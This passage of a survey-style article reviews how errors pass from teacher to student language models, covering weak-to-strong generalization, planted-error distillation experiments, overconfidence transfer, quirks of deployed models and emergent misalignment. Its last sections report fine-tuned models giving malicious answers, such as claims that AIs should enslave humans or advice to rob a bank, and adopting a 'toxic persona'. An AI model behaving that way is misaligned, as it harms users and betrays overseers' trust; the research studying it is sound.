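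### Students stronger than their teachers

The best-known experiment on pseudolabel correction in language models came from OpenAI and first appeared in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, and a second copy of the larger model on correct labels as a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

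$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The models were all base models from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute varied by a factor of ten million.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. They did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, usually recovering only about 10%.

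With instruction data, the teacher is usually the more capable model, which reverses this arrangement. The student can then correct the teacher only where it knows something the teacher doesn't. The similarity measure CAPA is meant to detect this kind of complementary knowledge.

Burns and colleagues also found that the students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they were copying some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task, though finding that peak takes correct labels. With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels exactly would recover none of the gap,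 because it would copy every error.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data is limited. They also tried an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's label. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. When the two models were close in size, the extra term helped little or even hurt.

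### Overfitting to the teacher's answers

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found similar trouble in mathematics, where the student learns from whole worked solutions. With Llama 3 8B as teacher, the 70B student recovered 7% of the gap on GSM8K (grade-school problems) and 36% on MATH (competition problems). The GSM8K gap was less than six points, so small changes in accuracy change the percentage recovered a lot.

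To fix this, they sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions on which most of the teacher's answers agreed. The student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3% on GSM8K and from 18.2% to about 34% on MATH, where it beat the copy trained on the reference solutions. Stricter filtering eventually did harm. The teacher was consistent mainly on easy questions, so the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. They recovered some of the loss by having the improved student answer the discarded questions and keeping its consistent answers. Like a vote among one teacher's samples, this filter would still let through errors the teacher makes consistently, such as the four-year rule for leap years.

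Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, explain mathematically why the kind of error matters. They model the task as predicting a number with a linear formula. A noisy teacher uses the right formula but adds random error, so a student trained on enough of its answers approaches the right formula. When the teacher is biased, meaning that its formula is wrong, more data only brings the student closer to the wrong formula.

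Holding the student near its starting point helps only in part. If $b_T^2$ is the squared bias of the teacher, $b_0^2$ that of the starting model, and $w$ the strength of the pull toward the starting model, the student's expected squared error is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+w}\right)^2 b_T^2 + \left(\frac{w}{1+w}\right)^2 b_0^2.$$

(The full result has a third term, which is never negative.) If both squared biases are 1, the sum is 1 with no pull, and its minimum is 0.5, at $w = 1$. No choice of $w$ brings it to zero, because the student is averaging two wrong answers.

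In the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pirate-style answers from a much weaker model, Falcon 7B. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 had listed "conduct" and "construct". The fine-tuned version said in pirate speech that it would help, but gave no rhymes. As an alternative, Somerstep and colleagues put some of the weak answers in a prompt and had the stronger model write new answers to the training questions. Falcon had named John Wayne as the star of a film, but GPT-3.5 correctly named Paul Newman while keeping the pirate style. This method works only if the stronger model can produce the right answer, so it helps little when the teacher is already the strongest model available.

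### The same number of errors in different places

The most direct comparison of random and systematic errors is in an appendix to the OpenAI paper. Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of a GPT-4-family model reading science questions. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than the teacher. The researchers then flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these was substantially more accurate than its labels.

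They also combined random and systematic errors by adding random flips to a teacher's labels. The student came close to the accuracy the teacher had before the flips. It removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as expected if the student fits whatever is predictable in its labels.

Fully fine-tuned language models behaved similarly. For the same number of wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster when they all fell on the longest prompts than when they came from a weak model. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. In the extreme case, the researchers wrote the teacher's label into every prompt so that the student could easily copy it, and the average gap recovered dropped from about 20% to 0.2%.

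Recent work on noise in fine-tuning has mostly used random errors. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B, all small or older models. The researchers flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in a sentiment task. In question answering, they replaced the same percentages of answers with answers to other questions. They measured accuracy for sentiment and F1 for question answering, where F1 is based on word overlap with the right answer.

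| Task and model | No errors | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2 0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

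On sentiment, 20% random errors reduced accuracy by less than four points, so all three students were far more accurate than their labels. At 40%, the right label is still the more common one, so an ideal student would lose no accuracy, but Qwen2 was less accurate than its labels. Unlike an ideal student, a real one has limited data and can memorize individual mistakes. Llama's question-answering scores are worse at 30% than at 40%, so chance differences between training runs probably account for some of the variation.

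In translation, replacing 40% of the reference sentences with unrelated ones lowered Llama 2's score only from 52.0 to 50.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. But these unrelated sentences are very unlike real translation mistakes, which can follow a pattern that the student could apply to new sentences, as when a teacher always mistranslates the same idiom. The paper also cites Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT, an older language model from Google, withstood artificial label noise but got substantially worse when the errors were realistic and depended on the input.

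### Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

A worked solution can reach a wrong answer even when most of its steps are sound, so a single label of "right" or "wrong" describes it poorly. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned students on reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions) from a Gemma 2 27B teacher, all of which led to incorrect answers. The table gives the results for the smallest Gemma student, which has 2 billion parameters.

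| Task | Human solutions | Teacher's traces, all wrong | Teacher's traces, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Python programs (MBPP) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | none available | 16% | 36% |

On all three tasks where both existed, the student performed better after training on a model's wrong traces than on correct human solutions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness, because the human solutions also differ in style. When the 27B model reworded the human solutions for MATH without changing their content, the student's accuracy rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9B student's rose from 30% to 37%. The researchers argue that students learn more easily from text resembling their own. That might also help explain how the students of Shi and colleagues could beat a copy trained on reference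 solutions.

Comparing wrong and correct traces from the same teacher better isolates the effect of correctness. Students trained on correct traces scored higher on three of the four tasks, and more than twice as high on Countdown, which needs an exact sequence of operations. On GSM8K there was little difference, but each set had only 594 examples. The wrong traces may also have covered harder problems, since they could only come from problems that the teacher sometimes failed. Each score is the best a student reached at any point during training, which inflates the results in every column.

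Chandra and colleagues read ten traces by the 27B model with wrong final answers and ten with correct ones. Six of the traces with wrong answers had only minor problems, such as an arithmetic slip, and four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the model counted the same course combinations more than once and still arrived at the right total. Filtering by final answer therefore removes some mostly sound reasoning and keeps some unsound reasoning.

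They then had the teacher write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct traces. The student's accuracy on MATH was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% with half, 12% with three quarters and 8% when all were flawed. The untrained model had solved 12%. Accuracy dropped most with the first quarter, when most solutions were still correct. The simple argument about random flips doesn't apply here, perhaps because the flawed solutions shared a pattern of inventing a formula when one was needed, even though the formulas differed.

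Havrilla and Iyer (2024), whom Chandra and colleagues cite, make a similar distinction. They found that language models tolerate large amounts of local error in their training data, such as a single miscalculation, but are very sensitive to even small amounts of logical error that corrupts every later step.

None of these experiments tests a capable teacher whose answers are mostly right but repeat one plausible misconception wherever it applies. The flipped labels have no pattern, the errors on the longest prompts are consistent but arbitrary, and the two-word rule is far cruder than a modern teacher model. The studies of reasoning traces measure how often the student is wrong, but not whether it makes the same mistakes as its teacher.

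## How particular teacher errors reach the student

A student that is wrong about as often as its teacher may still make different mistakes. Researchers can check this by planting a mistake in the teacher that the student would almost never make by itself, then looking for it in the student after training. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models. The students picked up more or less of the error depending on the training method, the length of training and whether they had ever made the mistake before.

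### A planted error

The task is to score eight items, such as products that match a shopping query, and return a list of their IDs and scores. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each teacher on lists that each had a 20% chance of ending after the seventh item. The teachers then left out the last item in 19% to 22% of their sampled answers. The students, which had learned the task from complete lists, made this mistake in at most one of about 800 samples.

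The error occurs after the seventh item, when the model either continues the list or ends it one item early. The teacher ends it early about one time in five, and SFT trains the student to do the same, as in the leap-year example. Fine-tuning on the teachers' samples raised the students' error rates by 19 to 23 percentage points, close to the teachers' rates.

### On-policy distillation and the two directions of KL

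In SFT, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. On-policy distillation, which Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, describe as a recent standard stage in training language models, uses the student's own text:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates its own probability for each token.
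3. Each token gets a score, $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_S$, where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for it.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores likelier and tokens with negative scores less likely.

On average, this procedure reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has two directions because it is not symmetrical. For the next token $v$, they are

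$$\text{forward: } \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. Both are zero when the two models agree exactly, but they can differ greatly when the student lacks one of the teacher's behaviors. If the teacher closes the list early 20% of the time and the student never does, forward KL is infinite at that choice and reverse KL is 0.22.

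SFT on a teacher's samples amounts to reducing forward KL on the teacher's text. Li and colleagues also built an on-policy version, which samples a token from the teacher at each position in the student's answer and trains the student to make that token more likely. This let them compare forward and reverse KL on the student's own text.

### Why a rare choice receives little gradient

Let $p$ be the student's probability of closing early, $q$ the teacher's, and $z = \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ the student's log-odds. Training changes $p$ by changing $z$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so $p$ barely changes when it is near zero.

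Under reverse KL, the slope with respect to $p$ is $\operatorname{logit} p - \operatorname{logit} q$. This grows only slowly as $p$ shrinks, so the factor $p(1-p)$ dominates. Under forward KL, the slope is $\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$, and its denominator cancels the factor. With learning rate $\eta$, the log-odds therefore move at

$$\text{reverse: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\operatorname{logit} q - \operatorname{logit} p), \qquad \text{forward: } 2\eta\,(q-p).$$

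The 2 appears because each update also moves the score of the alternative, continuing the list. For a teacher with $q = 0.2$ and a learning rate of 1, the speeds are:

| Student's starting probability of the error | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 3% | 0.122 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.20 |

When the student closes early 0.07% of the time, or about once in 1,400 tries, the push toward that error is almost 50 times weaker under reverse KL. In the sampled version of the method, the teacher can score only what the student writes, so it rarely has an early close to score. But sampling isn't the whole explanation, because the factor remains even if the calculation covers every token the student could have written.

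### The contrast within 42 steps

Li and colleagues trained students both ways for 42 steps of 128 prompts each, with the same starting model, teacher, prompts and learning rate. The table shows the increase in error rate, in percentage points.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B from 4B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
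| Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B from 9B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B from 9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B from 9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B from Olmo 3.1 32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

The last column isn't a fair comparison, because plain fine-tuning started from an earlier version of the student and ran for 71 steps. Plain fine-tuning on the Qwen3 teacher's samples still raised the error rate by about 10 points when it had the same starting point, number of steps and learning rate as reverse KL.

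Reverse KL did train the students. On Qwen3, it brought the student about 9% closer to the teacher on the rest of the text, mostly on the scores, but it changed the divergence at the choice of whether to close early by less than 1%. Forward KL reduced the divergence at that choice by 72% to 80%.

The same contrast appeared when teachers repeated an ID in the middle of the list, and when they wrote database queries for two results instead of one. A longer error transferred only in part. One teacher sometimes replaced a real ID with a made-up one ten tokens long. After only a few steps of training with forward KL, the student abandoned the real ID at the same place in 12% of samples but never produced the teacher's made-up one.

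To test whether the small gradient causes the contrast, Li and colleagues enlarged reverse KL's gradient at the choice after the seventh item to match the size of forward KL's, without changing its direction or the gradients at other positions. Students then acquired the error in every run, closing early in 20% of samples on Qwen3 and 24% on Llama, slightly more often than their teachers. Even tripling the gradient at that choice was enough to produce the error in 7% of Qwen3 samples.

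In the reverse test, they shrank forward KL's gradient at the same choice to the size of reverse KL's. This eliminated the error on Llama but only about halved it on Qwen3, where training on other parts of the text evidently also pushed the student toward closing early.

### Delayed rather than blocked

Reverse KL is also lowest when the student matches the teacher, so a student could still acquire the error with more training. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired it and ended near the teacher's rate, while the other five never exceeded one error in 800 samples. On the same task, two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs came to make the error consistently, a difference that Li and colleagues could not explain.

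The update formula correctly predicts the direction of change but not its speed. It implies a rise of 1.7 points on Qwen3 within 42 steps, but there was no rise. It also can't explain why some runs jump to the teacher's rate while others stay at zero. The formula treats each choice as separate, although all choices in a real model share the same parameters.

Students that already made the mistake occasionally had much less protection. Over 42 steps of reverse KL, the Qwen3 error rate rose by only 1 percentage point from a starting rate of 0.05%, but by about 12 points from 0.11%. For Qwen3.5 4B, the change from a small increase to a large one occurred at a starting rate between 0.09% and 0.33%.

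A student can also learn a rare choice along with a common one. Li and colleagues made a Qwen3 student that often ran past the end of the list but never closed it early. Training with reverse KL on a teacher with a planted error corrected the overrun but also taught the student to close early in 9% of samples. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overrun just as well and did not teach the student to close early.

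It isn't clear how far the delay protects students in practice. In a mathematics experiment with far more training, students learned phrases typical of the teacher that had never appeared in 1,024 of their own earlier answers. For the median phrase, training closed 97% of the gap between the student's initial frequency and the teacher's. These phrases may have been more likely for the student than the planted error was, but the result suggests that rarity alone offers little protection when training is long.

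### What greedy decoding misses

Developers often test models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. A student that ends a list too early one time in five when sampling can therefore pass every such test.

On Qwen3, 99.7% of greedy answers were valid after forward-KL training, although the students closed early in 13% of samples. Greedy decoding did not reveal the error planted in the teachers either. On Llama and Olmo, it did reveal some damage, with about 89% to 94% of answers valid against a possible maximum of 95.3%. Presumably the probability of a faulty token exceeded one half on some prompts.

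Li and colleagues recommend checking sampled answers and measuring, before training, how often the student already makes each of the teacher's errors. The measurement requires many samples. On Qwen3, an error that the student already made 0.11% of the time transferred rapidly. At that rate, 800 samples have a 41% chance of containing no example of the error, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 2,700 samples.

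### Teachers that cannot solve the problem

Experiments with planted errors don't show what happens when a teacher gets a whole problem wrong on its own. Yang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train students on two sets of 7,000 mathematics problems, one that both of the teachers they were comparing had solved and one that both had failed. With the better teacher, Qwen3 1.7B gained 13.4 points across six competition tests when trained on the solved problems and 13.7 when trained on the failed ones.

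So a teacher can give useful guidance on reasoning steps even when it doesn't reach the right answer. Its final answer also matters less here than in SFT because the student never trains on it. Yang and colleagues measured overall accuracy but did not check whether students picked up the teacher's particular misconceptions.

In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers per question from a student and compared the teacher's reverse-KL training signal for right and wrong ones. With Qwen3 32B as teacher and Qwen3 1.7B as student, the signal favored the wrong answer over the right one in 35% to 38% of the mathematics comparisons and 66% of those on SuperGPQA, a broad knowledge test. Using a larger teacher did not reliably reduce the problem. Because the signal adds up over all tokens, differences in answer length may explain part of these results.

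### Hallucination and memorization in translation

In machine translation, training small models on a large model's output was common before instruction data existed. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained large teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, then trained smaller students on the teachers' translations of the same source sentences. They also trained baseline models of the students' size on the original pairs.

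The students translated better than the baselines but memorized more. A model has memorized a sentence if it produces the complete training translation after reading at most three quarters of the source. For example, a Polish source cut off before the word for football was still translated as "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Among the translations that a model reproduced exactly, the memorized share was 57% higher for students than for baselines. This is surprising because the students had seen only about 18% of the original translations, the ones the teachers had reproduced word for word.

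Students also got stuck in loops 31% more often than baselines, where a loop means repeating the same pair of words at least ten times. The increase varied widely between languages, and there was none from Polish to English. The teachers looped less than both the students and the baselines, so the students did not simply copy the fault. But what the teachers wrote did affect it. When Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned the teachers on their cleanest data before having them write translations, looping in the students fell by 59%. The same amount of fine-tuning on random data did not reduce it.

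However, students rarely reproduced translations in which the teacher had little confidence, and on the worst sentence pairs they translated better than both the teacher and the baseline. This is consistent with the theory of pseudolabel correction, in which a student drops errors that don't fit the rest of its data.

### Overconfidence

A teacher can also pass on its overconfidence. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher that gave its chosen answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions an average probability of 74.5% but was right only 44.7% of the time. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. Another student was trained on the better-calibrated probabilities of a probe, a small classifier trained on the teacher's internal activity. It averaged 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy,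 which cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 21 points to 6.

Errors in a model's stated confidence carry over similarly. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a reasoning model reported 67.5% confidence on a group of questions that it answered correctly only 14.1% of the time. A copy trained on the model's own stated scores reported 75.6% on the same group, while a copy trained on a probe's scores reported 29.5%.

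A student can become overconfident even when its teacher's confidence is justified. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, study a form of on-policy distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as a correct solution, while the student sees only the question. If the model is right 95% of the time with the solution and 50% without it, a stated confidence of 95% is accurate for the teacher but far too high for the student.

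On science questions, this training raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 31% to 49% and its average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. The model was severely overconfident before the training, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose more. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score in the training text with the student's own measured success rate, average confidence fell to 38%, about 12 points below accuracy.

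Ordinary instruction data can presumably cause the same problem. A strong teacher can state a fact correctly without hedging, and a weaker student that learns its tone will sound equally sure when guessing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, for models that carry out long tasks, it is largely untested whether a teacher's calibration carries over to a smaller student.

### Quirks of deployed models

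A model can learn a mistake from training answers that are all correct if the examples are unevenly distributed. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in commercial models from late 2025. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

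An automated search found these cases. It writes prompts, has a language model score the replies for a chosen fault, and writes more prompts like those that scored worst. At the end of the search, 52% of Haiku's replies, 23% of GPT-5.1's and 9% of Opus's wrongly contradicted the user. Because the search selects for failures, these figures don't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use, but many of the faults still appeared when the prompts were reworded. Haiku's arithmetic error depended on the phrasing, with no clear pattern. Haiku denied the sum in all 20 tries when asked "Is this true: 2+5=7?" and in none when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

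The training data of these models is secret, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 250 of its training examples ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer correctly rejects the premise. Tülu 3 also rejected true premises. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accept true premises, the false denials became less common. This is good evidence that the examples caused the false denials. A filter for wrong answers would not have removed these examples, because their answers are correct.

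Other quirks had similar origins:

- In one mathematics dataset, many problems use LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and 65% of the answers call a Python package. Tülu 3 can't run code, so it sometimes makes up the results. Adding LaTeX to other problems increased its use of the package by 50% and lowered its accuracy.
- Just 220 examples teach Tülu 3 who made it. It sometimes says that the Allen Institute made other companies' models as well.
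- Some simple questions in the data have short stories as answers, which is plainly an error. Tülu 3 answers similar questions with a story about 8% of the time.

Murray and colleagues followed some of these quirks through DPO and reinforcement learning. The quirks became stronger or weaker without a clear pattern, but generally did not disappear.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how a quirk can spread when developers reuse a model's output as training data. It reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The reward used to train that personality had favored answers that mentioned such creatures. As these mentions became more common in answers with the personality, they increased almost as fast in answers without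 it.

OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers mentioned creatures such as goblins, some of the model's answers became SFT data, and SFT strengthened the habit of mentioning them. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 was released without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is consistent with the model inheriting the habit from the data, but OpenAI doesn't report training a version without those examples, so the share due to SFT is unknown. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the data. It found the cause after GPT-5.5's training had begun, so it added an instruction against the habit in Codex, its coding tool.

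## When the effect reaches beyond the flawed examples

Every error and habit described so far reached the student in roughly the form it had in the training data. But fine-tuning on flawed answers can also change a model's behavior on subjects the answers don't cover, and a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from answers that contain no flaws.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, give the fullest account of an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that each contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. It also gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers were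 claims that AIs should enslave humans, and others were plainly harmful or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 instead, the rate of malicious answers was about 50%.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. The 20% rate is on the high side. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions that Betley's team chose after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

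A control experiment suggests why the effect occurs. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for purposes such as teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned. The answers were the same in both datasets, so a filter that looked only at the answers could not distinguish the harmful dataset from the harmless one. The researchers hypothesize that the model generalizes from the intent the answers imply, which appears to be bad faith only when the user did not ask for the flaw.

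The models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, whereas models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing broad malice. The effect does not depend on earlier training as an assistant. A Qwen base model without such training also gave malicious answers after fine-tuning on insecure code.

### Bad advice in eight domains

Insecure code is a rather special kind of error. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested errors more like those an ordinary assistant makes. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd,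 such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, while the correct answers produced none. The degree of misalignment was similar across domains and greater than with insecure code. When a user needed money quickly, one model fine-tuned only on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

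Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often replied with satire or nonsense, which counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. Still, errors need not look outrageous to have a broad effect, and filters are most likely to miss subtle ones.

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it took 75%, and the effect was mild. Lower percentages may not be safe, because a test with 44 questions can easily miss rare misbehavior, and the researchers measured a change inside the model at much lower percentages.

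### A character that fits the data

To look inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. The search went as follows:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same questions, and record how active each feature is in each model.
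2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Add each feature to the original model's activity and check whether the model begins to misbehave. Then subtract it from the fine-tuned model's activity and check whether the misbehavior fades.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

Ten features controlled the misbehavior most strongly. The researchers named the most powerful one "toxic persona" because it responds to speech by morally questionable characters. It also responds to role-play prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. Several others relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. The activity of the toxic-persona feature alone separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. It was clearly elevated when only 5% of the answers were wrong, well before the 44 questions revealed any misalignment.

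The explanation Wang and colleagues draw from this fits the earlier account of systematic error. A model learns many kinds of characters from its general training text. If all the answers about cars are wrong, the SFT loss falls when the student learns to give wrong advice about cars, but it also falls when the student speaks as a character who gives bad advice about anything. The data contain no examples that would penalize the second solution, just as the leap-year data contain none that would penalize "divisible by four". A student that adopts the character also takes on its other behavior. Reasoning models gave some direct support for this. When the team used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or another alternative persona.

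The features also show that malice and inaccuracy are partly separate. Strengthening the toxic-persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Models trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in a feature for understatement and recommended fewer illegal acts than models trained on obviously wrong advice.

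A small amount of correct data reversed most of the effect. After the team fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice brought them down to 0.5% in the same number of steps. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) But the health advice did less to stop the model from writing insecure code, and some misbehavior on a wider set of questions had not returned to its original level after 180 steps. A low misalignment score on ordinary questions may therefore overstate the recovery.

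### How often it happens and whether stopping early avoids it

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions. A model counted as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. This test is stricter than comparing the insecure-code version with the original model, since almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little.

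GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both runs. Three others showed it in one of the two runs. Larger models were generally more affected. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67, but it depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

The effect also tended to appear late in training. In the seven affected runs, the model had already learned 93% of the task on average by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, and in five of the seven it had learned at least 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is mostly a product of overtraining and that developers can avoid it by stopping training early. If a company offers fine-tuning without access to checkpoints, a lower learning rate may work instead. With GPT-4o, it removed about three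 quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

But the task in this experiment was to write insecure code, so a checkpoint that had learned 93% of the task had learned most of the flaw. Early stopping kept the flaw from spreading to other behavior, but most of it remained in the model. Early stopping is therefore only a partial solution for a developer whose data contains accidental errors.

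Early stopping also worked much less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and none could learn 90% of it without becoming misaligned. This is partly because the sentence openings are about harm and safety, so a model that has learned to be reckless with patients will score badly on them even if it has not generalized far. But the kind of data clearly matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42% after training on bad medical advice.

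Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping, even for code. In their runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of misaligned choices began to climb after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at its task. Stopping then would have sacrificed some performance.

In the code experiment, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness built around common misconceptions, fell significantly in 13 runs, while scores on the alignment test fell significantly in seven. The 13 included runs with Llama models of 8 billion parameters, in which Schreiber and Goldstein found no emergent misalignment. Early stopping prevented the fall in 11 of the 13 runs, with almost no loss of performance on the task. So flawed answers in one field can make a small model less truthful in others without making it malicious, which seems the more likely danger with ordinary instruction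 data.

### Deliberate errors and honest ones

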